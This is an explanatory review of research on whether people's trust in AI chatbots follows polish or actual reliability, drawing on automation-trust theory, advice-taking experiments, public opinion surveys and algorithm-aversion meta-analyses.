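# Trust in AI tools: does it follow surface quality or reliability?

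## What calibrated trust is, and why polish can mislead

Trust in an AI tool is a person's belief that the tool will give good answers. It matters most when the person cannot check those answers, which is often the case with large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text and usually used through a chatbot. A patient asking about a rash, or a lawyer looking for a precedent, has to decide how much to rely on an answer without knowing whether it is correct, and may find out only later or never. The user can always see how fluent, confident, long and warm the answer is, and whether it cites anything. Whether trust follows these surface qualities or how often the tool is right is an empirical question, and researchers studied versions of it for decades before chatbots existed.

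### Trust, reliance and reliability

"I trust it" can mean that someone thinks well of a tool or that they do what it recommends. Researchers call the attitude trust and usually measure it by asking people. They call acting on the tool's answers reliance and measure it by watching what people do. Reliability is how often the tool's answers are correct on the task at hand, including when someone repeats or rewords the question.

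The distinction owes a lot to older work on automation, such as autopilots, alarms and factory controllers. Lee and See reviewed that work in *Trust in automation* (2004) and treated trust as an attitude. Beliefs about a system shape this attitude, which shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller but lack the time to switch it on. Another may doubt the controller but use it anyway because they have even less faith in their own skill. Researchers therefore can't infer reliance from a survey that finds high trust, or trust from heavy use.

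In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished between misuse and disuse of automation. Misuse is overreliance, in which people stop monitoring the system or let its output bias their decisions. Disuse is the neglect of automation that could have helped, usually because of frequent false alarms. These often occur because designers set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is. Lee and See give examples of both. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take over even as it crashed the aircraft. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a malfunctioning navigation system take them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost some of the benefits they might have brought.

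If both errors are harmful, Lee and See's first recommendation follows: "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust." They say appropriate trust requires calibration, resolution and specificity. Calibration is the match between a person's trust and the system's capability. People overtrust a system when their trust exceeds its capability and distrust it when their trust falls short. Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes, so someone with poor resolution trusts an excellent system about as much as a mediocre one. Specificity is whether trust attaches to the right function at the right moment. For example, a user might rely on a chatbot for grammar but be wary when it supplies a legal citation.

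Research on automation does not settle whether trust in AI tools will follow reliability or surface quality. In simulated process plants, trust followed performance rather closely. Operators' trust in a controller fell after a fault and recovered gradually, while their trust in similar controllers that worked independently held steady. A simple equation for how trust decays and recovers accounted for 60% to 86% of the variation in how much operators relied on the automation. But in studies of websites covered by the same review, trust often depended on features with no obvious link to what the system could do. In an online survey of more than 1,400 people, credibility rested heavily on response speed, a listed street address and photographs of the organisation. A likely reason for the difference is that the plant operators could watch the machinery succeed or fail, while visitors to a website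 mostly could not. Chatbot users can sometimes see whether an answer works, for example by running code, but often they cannot.

### How experiments measure reliance

Psychologists commonly study how advice affects decisions using a design called the judge-adviser system. A person, the judge, answers a question alone, sees an adviser's answer, and then answers again. The change between the judge's two answers measures the advice's influence.

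With numerical questions the measure is a fraction. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, had participants, nearly all of them students, estimate people's weight from head-and-shoulders photographs, gave them an adviser's estimate, and let them revise. They then calculated:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |advice − first estimate|

A judge who first estimates 150 pounds, receives advice of 170 and settles on 165 has moved 15 of a possible 20 pounds, which gives the advice a weight of 0.75. A weight of 0 means the judge ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means the judge adopted it fully.

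When a question has a few fixed options, researchers instead count how often people switch answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants answer 30 questions on subjects such as physics, logic and probability, discuss five of them with an LLM instructed to argue for a particular answer, and then answer those five again. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) used a trivia tournament in which teams of experienced players agreed on a guess, saw the guesses of two AI teammates with confidence scores and explanations, and then committed to a final answer.

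Overreliance is the share of wrong advice that people accept, and underreliance is the share of right advice that they reject. Discrimination is the ability to tell the tool's right answers from its wrong ones. A simple measure of it is the acceptance rate for right advice minus the acceptance rate for wrong advice. Someone who accepts all the right advice and none of the wrong advice scores 100 points, while someone who accepts everything, or decides by coin toss, scores zero. The most informative cases are those where the person's initial answer differs from the tool's, because keeping an answer that the tool agrees with reveals little about reliance.

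A low average error rate can hide a situation in which people go wrong most of the time, so it matters which cases a rate covers. In Gor and colleagues' tournament, skilled trivia teams playing a familiar game missed only 3.9% of their opportunities to gain from a correct AI suggestion (underreliance), and they gave up a correct answer because of a wrong suggestion at a rate of 1.7%. But when one of the two AI teammates repeated the team's own wrong answer, underreliance rose to 64.5%.

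### An example with 100 questions

In a hypothetical case, an AI answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. A user accepts 90% of the right answers and 85% of the wrong ones.

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| User accepts | 72 | 17 | 89 |
| User rejects | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The user accepts 89 out of 100 answers from a tool that is right 80 times. If acceptance is used as the measure of trust, average trust is 9 points too high. Someone who looked only at that gap would conclude that the user mildly overtrusts the tool, and might recommend a warning label.

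The larger fault is that the user accepts right and wrong answers at almost the same rate, with a discrimination of 5 points. Of the 89 answers the user accepted, 72 (81%) were right, hardly better than the 80% expected from picking answers at random. Of the 11 the user rejected, eight were right.

Now suppose the warning works, and acceptance drops by 9 points, to 81% of right answers and 76% of wrong ones. The user accepts 80 answers, so average trust matches reliability exactly. But the user handles only about 70 answers correctly, by accepting a right one or rejecting a wrong one, down from 75. The warning led the user to reject roughly seven more right answers and roughly two more wrong ones. It helps overall only if acting on a wrong answer does more than four times the harm of rejecting a right one, which may be true for drug doses but is unlikely for restaurant tips. A different user,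 who accepted 95% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones, would also accept 80 in total but would handle 92 correctly.

Accepting more answers than the tool gets right can also be reasonable. Suppose a tool gets 80 of 100 answers right. Someone who can't tell which are wrong and has no better source does best by accepting all 100, if all mistakes are equally bad. Lee and See similarly note that it can be appropriate to rely on imperfect automation while knowing that some outcomes will be wrong. This person should believe each answer is 80% likely to be right, but may sensibly accept more than 80% of them. A raw acceptance rate is therefore weak evidence of overtrust, and discrimination between right and wrong answers is usually more informative.

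### Why people read polish as competence

To tell right answers from wrong ones, a person needs some cue that differs between them. When the answers come from other people, confidence and good wording often work as that cue.

In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) ran three experiments in which college students compared two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated, and the other gave more extreme probabilities than the results justified. Wake Forest University's press release on the research, *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), reports that both advisers called the same number of the 24 stocks correctly, and that two thirds of the students said they would rather hire the overconfident one. In the third experiment, the adviser's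 confidence even affected how many correct calls the students thought the adviser had made. Price and Stone proposed that people use a confidence heuristic, assuming that the more confident adviser knows more and is right more often.

Their two advisers differed in confidence but were equally accurate. Sah and colleagues varied confidence and accuracy independently. Participants who never learned whether their adviser was right gave a confident adviser a weight of 0.93 and an unconfident one 0.60. Accuracy made no meaningful difference, with weights of 0.77 for accurate advisers and 0.79 for inaccurate ones. When participants got free feedback on each answer, they weighted advisers by accuracy instead. Another group could buy feedback for one lottery ticket each time, which would have shown them whether the adviser's confidence was justified, but they were less likely to buy it when the adviser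 was confident. Over five photographs, they bought it 0.63 times on average with a confident adviser and 1.58 times with an unconfident one.

Not everyone treats high confidence as a sign of expertise. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that reflective thinkers rate moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, except when the situation is highly certain. In Price and Stone's third experiment, however, students who enjoy effortful thinking tended to be somewhat more drawn to the extreme adviser. The findings may be compatible, since reflective thinking and enjoying effortful thinking are different traits, but it would be rash to assume that thoughtful people are immune to the effect of confidence.

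Processing fluency is the ease a person feels when taking something in, whereas confidence is a message about the answer. Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, survey experiments on its effects. Reber and Schwarz found that people more often judged statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" true when strong contrast with the background made them easy to read. Aphorisms also seem truer when they rhyme, so people find "birds of a feather flock together" more believable than "birds of a feather flock conjointly". Repeating a statement has the same effect, even when people do not recognise the repetition. People seem unable to tell where the feeling of ease comes from, and it increases belief whatever its source. Coherent text is also easier to process, so a chatbot's orderly prose plausibly becomes somewhat more believable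 in the same way.

Reber and Unkelbach argue that fluency, the ease with which a statement is processed, is a sound cue to truth if most of the statements a person has met are true. A statement that is easy to process because it, or something like it, is familiar is then more likely than not to be true. People also seem to learn this cue from experience. In an experiment by Unkelbach, people first saw statements whose truth was known. For one group, all the easy-to-read statements were false and all the hard-to-read ones were true. Afterwards, that group tended to believe the hard-to-read statements, and the reversal also appeared when the ease came from repetition instead of visual contrast. People can learn to interpret polish differently, provided they find out which statements were true.

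There is a similar case for trusting confidence. Sah and colleagues point out that when researchers let advisers express their natural confidence, it often rose with accuracy, although the link can be weak. Written work can also be a guide to competence. Koch (2026) observes in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* that without tools, output closely tracks competence, so a novice's essay typically reads like one. Much of the knowledge a human writer needs to make an answer about tax law sound right also makes it right. Koch argues that AI assistance breaks the link between output and competence, because a novice can now hand in work that looks like an expert's.

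### How polish loses its value

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows what happens when the link breaks. The chance that a polished answer is right depends on how often right answers are polished, how often wrong ones are, and how common right answers were to begin with:

P(right | polished) = P(polished | right) × P(right) ÷ [P(polished | right) × P(right) + P(polished | wrong) × P(wrong)]

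As an invented example, suppose 70% of the answers people give on some topic are correct, and 80% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones are polished. Then a polished answer is correct with probability 0.56 ÷ 0.65, or about 86%, while an unpolished one is correct 40% of the time. So a reader who knows nothing about the topic can still sort answers fairly well by how they sound.

If an LLM also answers 70% of the same questions correctly, but polishes 98% of its right answers and 95% of its wrong ones, a polished answer is right with probability 0.686 ÷ 0.971, or about 71%. That is barely above the 70% for all its answers. Roughness still carries a little information, since an unpolished answer is right 48% of the time, but only 29 answers in 1,000 are unpolished. How much polish reveals about correctness depends on the ratio between the two polishing rates. In the human case, right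 answers are 2.7 times as likely as wrong ones to be polished, compared with 1.03 times for the LLM. Making every answer sound better, including the wrong ones, moves that ratio towards 1.

A reader who applies the human habit to the LLM will give a typical answer an 86% chance of being correct when the true figure is 71%, overtrusting it by about 15 points. If the LLM's accuracy rises to 95% and the polishing rates stay the same, the same habit produces a belief about 9 points too low. Uninformative polish reliably makes it harder to tell right answers from wrong ones, but whether it also causes overtrust depends on how accurate the tool is. A more accurate tool makes fewer errors, but in this calculation the remaining ones are no easier to spot.

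The trivia tournament gives some evidence of how close real systems come to the second case. When players and AI disagreed, using the AI's stated confidence to pick the correct answer worked about as well as chance. Gor and colleagues found that coherent reasoning and a grasp of the question predicted a correct AI answer, but players' trust followed other features, such as surface similarity and the presence of quotations. So even strong players may attend to the wrong clues in an AI's answer.

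### What would count for and against the claim

If trust follows surface quality rather than reliability, people's reliance on a tool should change when experimenters alter how its answers look but not whether they are correct. Reliance should also barely change when the tool is right more or less often but its answers look the same. The claim needs both results, because the first alone would show only that polish has some influence, which few would dispute, and reliability could still have more.

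The claim would be weaker if people accepted right answers much more often than equally polished wrong ones, or if their reliance dropped after errors and stayed down. This is plausible, because Jones and colleagues found that people came to rely more on helpful LLMs than on unhelpful ones when they learned the correct answers afterwards. They also cite earlier studies in which people adapted to a human adviser's quality without feedback, for instance because the adviser's guesses were far worse than their own. Algorithm aversion, the preference for a human's advice over a machine's of equal or better quality, would also count against the claim if it persists however good the machine's answers look.

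Much of the available evidence addresses only part of this question. Surveys can measure how much people trust a tool, but not whether it deserves that trust. Records of use show how much people rely on a tool, usually without recording which answers were correct. And when polish and correctness rise together, as they tend to in human work, finding that people follow polished answers doesn't show which of the two they are responding to.

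Trust may also follow other things, such as the maker's reputation or the user's prior opinion. The trivia teams who stuck with a wrong guess because one AI teammate shared it were responding to agreement, possibly without considering how the answer looked or how reliable the tool had been. Without the judge's first answer, an experimenter could not tell these cases apart.

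## What people say in surveys about trusting and using AI

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports on a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults by the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation. When asked "Do you ever use an artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot?", 49% said yes. In 2024, 33% told Pew that they had ever used one. The earlier wording also counted people who had tried a chatbot once and given up, so comparing the two figures probably understates the growth in use. Over the same period, the share with little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly stayed at 59%.

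Use has grown in other countries too. According to the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), weekly use of tools such as ChatGPT across six countries rose from 18% to 34% in a year.

The Next Web quotes Gottfried's summary of American opinion: "They may use it, but they're still highly skeptical of it." The suggestion that people rely on AI while distrusting it is only partly true of most users.

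### Users and non-users

In November 2025 NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, asked 1,090 US adults, "In general, how much do you trust the information provided by AI?" According to its *AI Adoption Report* (2026), 5% answered "a lot", 45% "some", 31% "not much" and 19% "not at all". Trust was much higher among people who used AI more. Among those who use it daily in their personal lives, 80% had at least some trust, compared with 56% of occasional users and 20% of people who never use it.

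Combined with the size of each group, these figures imply that about two thirds of personal users trust AI's information at least somewhat, and that never-users make up roughly three fifths of the people who have little or no trust. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, found a similar split in a poll of 1,343 US adults in February and March 2026. Among those who had used AI for advice on their physical health in the past year, 69% trusted it a great deal or a fair amount to provide reliable health information, compared with 18% of those who had not.

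The people who distrust AI are partly different from the people who use it. Still, about a third of people who use AI for personal purposes have little or no trust in its information.

NORC suggests that familiarity with AI builds confidence in it. It is at least as plausible that confidence leads people to use AI, since people who expect wrong answers have less reason to start. When Gottfried and colleagues asked non-users why they don't use chatbots, 45% called distrust of the chatbots' accuracy a major reason and another 30% a minor one. Lack of interest was a more common major reason, at 60%. Both effects may be real, but to separate them researchers would have to follow the same people from before they start using AI.

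### What respondents have in mind

The level of trust a survey reports also depends on which answers are counted as trust. Raynes and Maese, in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, report that only 4% of Americans who use AI for health information strongly trust its accuracy. Their survey had more than 5,500 respondents between October and December 2025, according to HealthDay's *One in Four Use AI for Health Information* (2026). The 4% isn't directly comparable with KFF's 69%, because it covers only the strongest answer, while KFF added together the top two. NORC's results likewise put the share of Americans who trust AI at either 5% or half, depending on which answers are counted.

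The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026* surveyed almost 100,000 people online in 48 markets, according to the University of Oxford. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reports that 44% of active users in the survey trust AI-generated news. That is less than half, but more than the 37% of the whole sample who trust news in general.

| Source | Who answered | What they judged | Result |
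|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues | US adults | Whether US companies will develop and use AI responsibly | 8% quite a bit or a great deal of confidence, 25% some |
| NORC | US adults | Information provided by AI | 5% a lot of trust, 45% some |
| KFF | US users of AI for physical health | Reliability of AI for health information | 69% a great deal or a fair amount of trust |
| Raynes and Maese | US users of AI for health | Accuracy of AI health information | 4% strong trust |
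| The Decoder | Active users | AI-generated news | 44% trust |

Respondents also differ in what they take "AI" to mean. When Pew asked people which type of AI first came to mind, 29% named chatbots, 8% robots or science fiction, 7% images and videos, and 3% search engines. Two people who tell NORC that they have "not much trust" in AI may therefore be judging different things, and neither is necessarily judging the chatbot they use.

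### Why people use tools they doubt

People most often say they use AI because it is convenient. In KFF's March poll, 65% of those who had used AI for health said wanting quick or immediate information was a major reason. In a PBS report, an assistant principal in Alabama, who sometimes works 70 hours a week, describes using chatbots to decide whether an ailment needs a doctor's appointment. She says she doesn't have the time for something that feels minor.

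Her account also fits the idea that people accept doubtful answers when little depends on them. An earlier KFF poll found that about half of the public trusted chatbots on practical tasks such as cooking, while 56% of people who used or interacted with AI were not confident that its health information was accurate. Trust that varies by task in this way is a crude form of the specificity that Lee and See ask for. But people also use chatbots when more depends on the answer. In the Pew survey, 42% of chatbot users said they use them for medical advice.

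People who doubt an AI tool can still sensibly ask it a serious question if they check the answer afterwards. KFF found that 58% of people who used AI for physical health later followed up with a doctor or other provider, and 42% of those who used it for mental health followed up with a mental health professional. Some of the rest presumably had nothing that needed attention. Raynes and Maese estimate that about 14 million American adults have skipped a visit to a provider after using AI. That estimate includes both people who didn't need the visit and people who missed treatment they needed.

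Others use AI because they lack a better source. About one in five people in KFF's survey who used AI for health information said that being unable to afford a provider was a major reason, rising to 32% of those with household incomes below $40,000. Among users under 30, 38% cited having no regular provider or being unable to get an appointment, compared with 6% of users aged 50 and over. West Health, which worked with Gallup on the survey that Raynes and Maese report, found that 21% of recent users turned to AI partly because a provider had dismissed or ignored them in the past. Like the operator who doubts a controller but uses it anyway, these people only have to think the chatbot is better than the alternative to use it.

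However, lack of access explains only a minority of use. In the Pew survey, 66% of upper-income adults use chatbots, compared with 41% of lower-income adults. Poorer Americans would use them most if lack of access were the main cause. Few people treat AI as a replacement for experts. According to YouGov, 8% of Americans turn to AI first for health information, while 22% go first to a health professional.

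The remaining explanation is that people trust the tool they use but not "AI" or its makers. ABC News' *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (2026) describes a CNN poll in which 69% trusted AI companies only a little or not at all to do what is best for their users. People can doubt a company's motives and still find its product accurate. In a Pew survey, 58% of chatbot users said chatbots help how informed they are, and only 10% said they hurt it. The Reuters Institute found that trust in AI tools is concentrated among the major brands, with ChatGPT in the lead. This fits the explanation, but it also means that people may trust names they know.

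Young adults perhaps show most clearly that people can use AI and trust its information while doubting that it will be good for society. Pew found that 66% of people under 30 use chatbots, but only 14% expect AI to be good for society over the next 20 years, while 48% expect it to be bad. In the NORC survey, 55% of the same age group had at least some trust in AI's information. These attitudes are still related, since people in NORC's data who trust that information are much more likely to think AI will improve society. Asking the same people about "AI", its makers and the chatbot they last used would be a stronger test of how much their attitudes differ.

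### Age, education and access to care

Age predicts use much better than it predicts trust. In the Pew survey, use falls from 66% among people under 30 to 23% among those 65 and over. In NORC's survey, 55% of adults aged 18 to 29 and 50% of those 60 and over had at least some trust in AI's information. The share was lowest among people aged 30 to 44, at 42%. NORC attributes this dip to informed scepticism in a generation that has seen technology bubbles burst, but it offers no direct evidence. Some of the dip could also be chance, because the 1,090 respondents were split into four age groups.

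Trust varied more consistently with education and income. It rose from 41% among people with a high school education or less to 61% among those with a bachelor's degree or more, and from 35% among people with incomes under $30,000 to 58% among those with incomes of $100,000 or more. More educated people may be better at getting good answers or at spotting bad ones. They also use AI more, which could account for much of the gap.

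*AI Is Changing How Americans Access Health Information* (Burke-Garcia, 2025) reports a NORC survey of 1,096 US adults from October 2025, in which 27% had used AI for health information at least once. Six per cent trusted it more than their own provider, and 15% trusted it equally. In NORC's follow-up, *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps*, use rose most among adults aged 45 and over and first-time users, and trust was slightly higher among people without regular access to care. If that difference in trust is real, it may be because these people have less professional advice to compare the answers with. They are unlikely to be getting better answers, because the chatbots available to them are largely the same as those available to everyone else.

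### Whether people check

Surveys suggest that many people don't regularly check AI output. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) cites a 2025 global study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying its accuracy and over half reported mistakes at work from relying on it too much. The paper also cites a survey by EY, another accounting firm, in which fewer than a third of users regularly verified AI content.

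Because the 66% is a share of employees, it doesn't show how often each of them skips the check. Ryser and colleagues' own survey suggests a milder reading. They asked 192 people, nearly all in Germany and Switzerland, mostly open questions about ChatGPT in December 2024 and January 2025. Of those who used LLMs, 38% said they always verify the output, 51% said they do so selectively and 11% said they never do. By that count, 62% skip the check at least sometimes, close to the Melbourne figure, but most of them check at other times. One participant was more likely to verify an answer when a mistake would have serious consequences, when they couldn't judge the answer from their own knowledge, or when it seemed illogical.

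Checking only some answers is sensible if people choose the right ones. Several participants said they verify only answers that seem wrong, unclear or strange. Among those who had noticed hallucinations (plausible but false output), 58% said they recognized them by their poor content quality. A false answer that reads well would not prompt a check, so the user would not remember it as an error. These accounts support the claim that surface quality guides reliance, even though most participants describe themselves as careful.

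People may also overstate how much they check AI output. Some participants who said they verified everything also admitted to accepting AI summaries uncritically. Records of what people click would be better evidence than their recollections.

There is a similar gap between how many people want citations and how many use them. Roughly half of US adults told NORC that clear sourcing would make them more confident in AI health information, and a fifth of Ryser and colleagues' participants wanted LLMs to cite sources consistently. But only 4% of active users in the *Digital News Report* regularly click through to the original sources. These are different groups answering about different subjects, so the comparison is loose. Still, a citation can reassure readers who never open it, whether or not it supports the answer.

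### What happens to trust after an error

About two thirds of Ryser and colleagues' participants had noticed a hallucination. When asked how such experiences affected their trust, 49% said it had not changed, 20% described a minor decrease and 31% a significant loss. The researchers conclude that people recalibrate their trust rather than abandon it.

That reading is plausible but generous. Someone who already expected mistakes has no reason to lose trust on meeting one, and some participants had been sceptical from the start. Others may have kept trusting ChatGPT more than its accuracy justified. Telling the two groups apart would require knowing how often ChatGPT answered each person's questions correctly. The loss of trust is also hard to interpret, because the questionnaire included an example of a hallucination. At least two participants apparently first learned of the problem from the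 survey and lost trust while filling it in. Their reaction suggests that learning about errors can lower trust among people who were unaware of them.

Use seems to have changed less. A few participants went back to ordinary web searches or used ChatGPT only for supporting tasks, while another had become suspicious of it but used it no less. Participants were recruited through a university's channels, LinkedIn and email, so the percentages are a poor guide to the wider public. They were also surveyed only once, so the results cannot show whether trust that falls after an error later recovers.

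### Whether trust matches accuracy

One participant trusted ChatGPT's information "100%" if it was fine for it to be wrong, but only 70–80% if it had to be correct. Since the tool's accuracy doesn't depend on what the user has at stake, the answer seems to describe how ready this person was to act on the output, which is closer to reliance than to trust. Such differences don't show up on ordinary survey scales. A person who believes a chatbot is correct 60% of the time and one who believes it is correct 95% of the time could both accurately answer "some trust."

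High satisfaction with AI health answers doesn't show that the answers are accurate. Yam (2026) reports in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* that nearly all Americans who use chatbots for health find the information helpful. In KFF's March poll, 92% of those who used AI for physical health were at least somewhat satisfied with the quality of the responses. Many of the answers may well have been good, but a patient who is falsely reassured and recovers anyway will probably be satisfied too.

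KFF's June 2026 poll came closer to asking whether people can tell true AI answers from false ones. ABC News reports that 56% of people who use AI for health at least monthly were confident they could tell true from false in a chatbot's health information, with younger adults more confident than older ones. These are people's own estimates of their skill. To test them, a pollster would have to give the same people correct and incorrect answers that read equally well and see which ones they accept.

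## Experiments on machine and human advisers: algorithm aversion and appreciation

Psychologists studied how people choose between human and machine advice, often with money at stake, well before pollsters asked about chatbots. Their results seem to conflict. In some experiments people preferred human advice, which is called algorithm aversion, and in others they preferred the machine's, which is called algorithm appreciation. In the two papers that named these effects, the machine's advice was only a number, without fluent prose or citations that might impress participants. They could judge it only by its source and, in some cases, by how well that source had done before.

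### Seeing an algorithm make mistakes

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies. In the first, 361 people at a university laboratory acted as business school admissions officers. They saw details of real past applicants, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted how each had later ranked among classmates. They also learned that the admissions office had a statistical model built on the same information. Then they had to bet on either the model or themselves for a whole set of ten forecasts, earning $1 for each one within five percentiles of the truth.

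One group bet right away. The other groups first went through 15 practice applicants. For each one, they saw their own forecast, the model's, or both, depending on the group, and then learned the true result.

People's average error was 15–29% larger than the model's in the admissions task, and 90–97% larger in a second task, ranking US states by their number of airline passengers. But in all four studies that varied what people saw, those who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to bet on it than those who had not. Of the people who saw both sets of forecasts, 83% saw the model beat the human. In three of the four studies, even those who saw the model win chose it significantly less often than people who had never seen it perform. Seeing the human's larger errors did not make people significantly less likely to bet on the human. The pattern also held when the human was a stranger,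 so pride in one's own judgment can't fully explain it.

Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a human who makes the same mistake. Participants' ratings of general confidence support this, but their specific expectations support it less clearly. In the larger airline study, people who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, and themselves about 17. Those who had seen only the model's forecasts expected it to get 15 right, and those who had seen only their own expected to get eight right, about half as many in each case. The model actually got six right and the humans two, so experience made people more realistic about both.

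Most participants who were equally confident in the model and the human bet on the human, especially if they had seen the model perform. Participants also thought that humans were better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. This belief gave them some reason to treat a human's past errors as a weaker guide to future performance than the model's, although the humans in these studies did not catch up with the model.

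### Preferring the algorithm

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found the opposite preference in *Algorithm appreciation*, using the judge-adviser design. In their first experiment, 202 people estimated a man's weight from a photograph and then received advice of 163 pounds, one pound below the truth. Some read that the advice came from an algorithm, and others read that it was the average estimate of earlier participants. Both descriptions were true, since the algorithm averaged earlier guesses. On average, people gave the advice a weight of 0.45 when they thought it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from people.

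The result was similar when participants predicted the chart positions of songs (0.37 against 0.21) and when they predicted how much a stranger would like a potential date (0.38 against 0.26). The 119 academic researchers whom Logg and colleagues asked to predict the dating result wrongly expected, on average, that people would give more weight to the human advice.

Whether a gap of 0.15 is large depends on how much individuals vary. Researchers often express this with Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals spread around their group's average. In the weight-guessing experiment the standard deviation was about 0.36:

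d = (0.45 − 0.30) ÷ 0.36 ≈ 0.42

By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.42 means that a random person from the algorithm group would give the advice more weight than a random person from the other group about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. So people do tend to favour the algorithm, though many individuals go against this tendency.

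Professional experience weakened the preference for algorithmic advice. Logg and colleagues gave the same forecasting questions and advice to 301 members of the public and 70 national security professionals, who forecast more often in their work. The public gave the advice more weight when it was labelled as algorithmic. The professionals heavily discounted advice from either source, and their final forecasts were less accurate than the public's when the advice came from an algorithm.

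### How both findings can be true

Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm perform, and neither had the participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments who were most willing to use it. To test whether this mattered, Logg and colleagues reused the airline task without showing anyone a track record. They found that 88% of people bet on the model over another participant's estimate, and 66% bet on it over their own. People therefore tend to favour the algorithm at first, though somewhat less when the alternative is their own judgment, and can turn against it after seeing it make mistakes.

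The results also depend on how each team measured reliance. In an all-or-nothing bet, someone who comes to think a model is slightly worse than a human has to abandon it completely. In the judge-adviser design, the same person could move a little less towards its advice. A small change in opinion can therefore look like outright rejection in the bet but have little measured effect in the judge-adviser design.

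Participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments learned the right answer after every practice forecast. Chatbot users often don't find out whether an answer was right, so a chatbot's errors may not put them off in the same way.

### Subjective tasks and the fear of being an average case

People's willingness to use an algorithm also depends on the task. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) cite work by Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019) as showing that consumers are generally hesitant to use algorithms for tasks that seem subjective. Logg and colleagues' dating experiment doesn't fit this view well, because predicting romantic attraction is highly subjective. However, those participants were predicting someone else's taste, and their own dates weren't at stake. People may be warier of an algorithm that chooses for them.

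Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) reported that people prefer a human medical provider to an AI one. A possible reason is uniqueness neglect, the belief that an AI will treat a patient as an average case and miss what is particular about them. This concern is reasonable if the AI has little information about the patient, but less so if it uses the same information a doctor would.

Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, reanalysed Longoni and colleagues' data and found that people preferred the human only when both providers had equally good records. When participants knew that the AI had performed better, they clearly preferred it, which counts against the idea that people ignore reliability. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants saw the model outperform the human and still rejected it, perhaps because they had watched it make individual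 mistakes, which a summary of past performance leaves out.

### What the meta-analyses find

Qin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in the meta-analysis *AI aversion or appreciation?*, combined 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They predicted that people would favour AI only where it seems more capable than humans and the task seems to need no personalisation. On average, people favoured AI in those cases (d = 0.27) and humans in all others (d = −0.50). MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) gives fraud detection as an example of a task where people favour AI, and therapy and job interviews as examples where they favour humans.

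The averages fit the prediction, but they don't show that people prefer AI where it is better. According to MIT Sloan, coders rated how capable AI seemed in each context and how much personalisation the task needed. The analysis therefore compares participants' preferences with other people's impressions of AI, and the two could agree even where both are wrong. The framework also predicts the results of individual experiments only loosely. When Qin and colleagues excluded outliers in a supplementary analysis, the range likely to contain 80% of new results for the favourable tasks ran from −0.14 to 0.67, which includes mild aversion. The articles in the meta-analysis date from 2022 or earlier, so they mostly concern systems older than today's chatbots.

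Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, analysed 440 effect sizes from 76,142 people and found an average d of −0.21. On the bell-curve reading, a random person judging a human would respond more favourably than a random person judging an AI about 56% of the time. Their published *Descriptive Statistics* show how much the average hides:

| Studies grouped by | Group | Average d |
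|---|---|---|
| Human alternative | Expert | −0.27 |
| | Non-expert | 0.01 |
| AI's performance against the human's | Inferior | −0.53 |
| | Equivalent | −0.23 |
| | Superior | −0.11 |
| Task | Objective | −0.19 |
| | Subjective | −0.26 |
| Period | 2015–2019 | −0.42 |
| | 2020 onwards | −0.12 |

The first comparison helps reconcile the two founding papers with later work. Logg and colleagues mostly compared an algorithm with anonymous participants, while 81% of the effects in this synthesis come from comparisons with a human expert. A patient who prefers a doctor to an AI and a student who prefers an AI to another student's guess may both be favouring whichever source seems more expert.

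Aversion was strongest where the AI was worse than the human and close to zero where it was better, so people do respond to relative quality. But they did not clearly prefer the AI even when it was better. These figures cover only the 37.5% of effects with a recorded performance level, and they compare different experiments, which may differ in other ways.

The gap between subjective and objective tasks was too small to rule out chance, so the synthesis gives little support to the idea that subjectivity is a major cause of aversion. There is clearer evidence that aversion has declined over time. For judgments of competence and performance, the average since 2020 is 0.02, or essentially no aversion. The trend may well have continued after 2023, but the synthesis includes no later articles.

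The two syntheses disagree about robots. Qin and colleagues found stronger appreciation for physical robots than for intangible algorithms, while Zehnle and colleagues found the strongest aversion towards robots. Zehnle and colleagues' result is based on only 13 effect sizes, but the disagreement is still a reason to treat the subgroup results in both syntheses as tentative.

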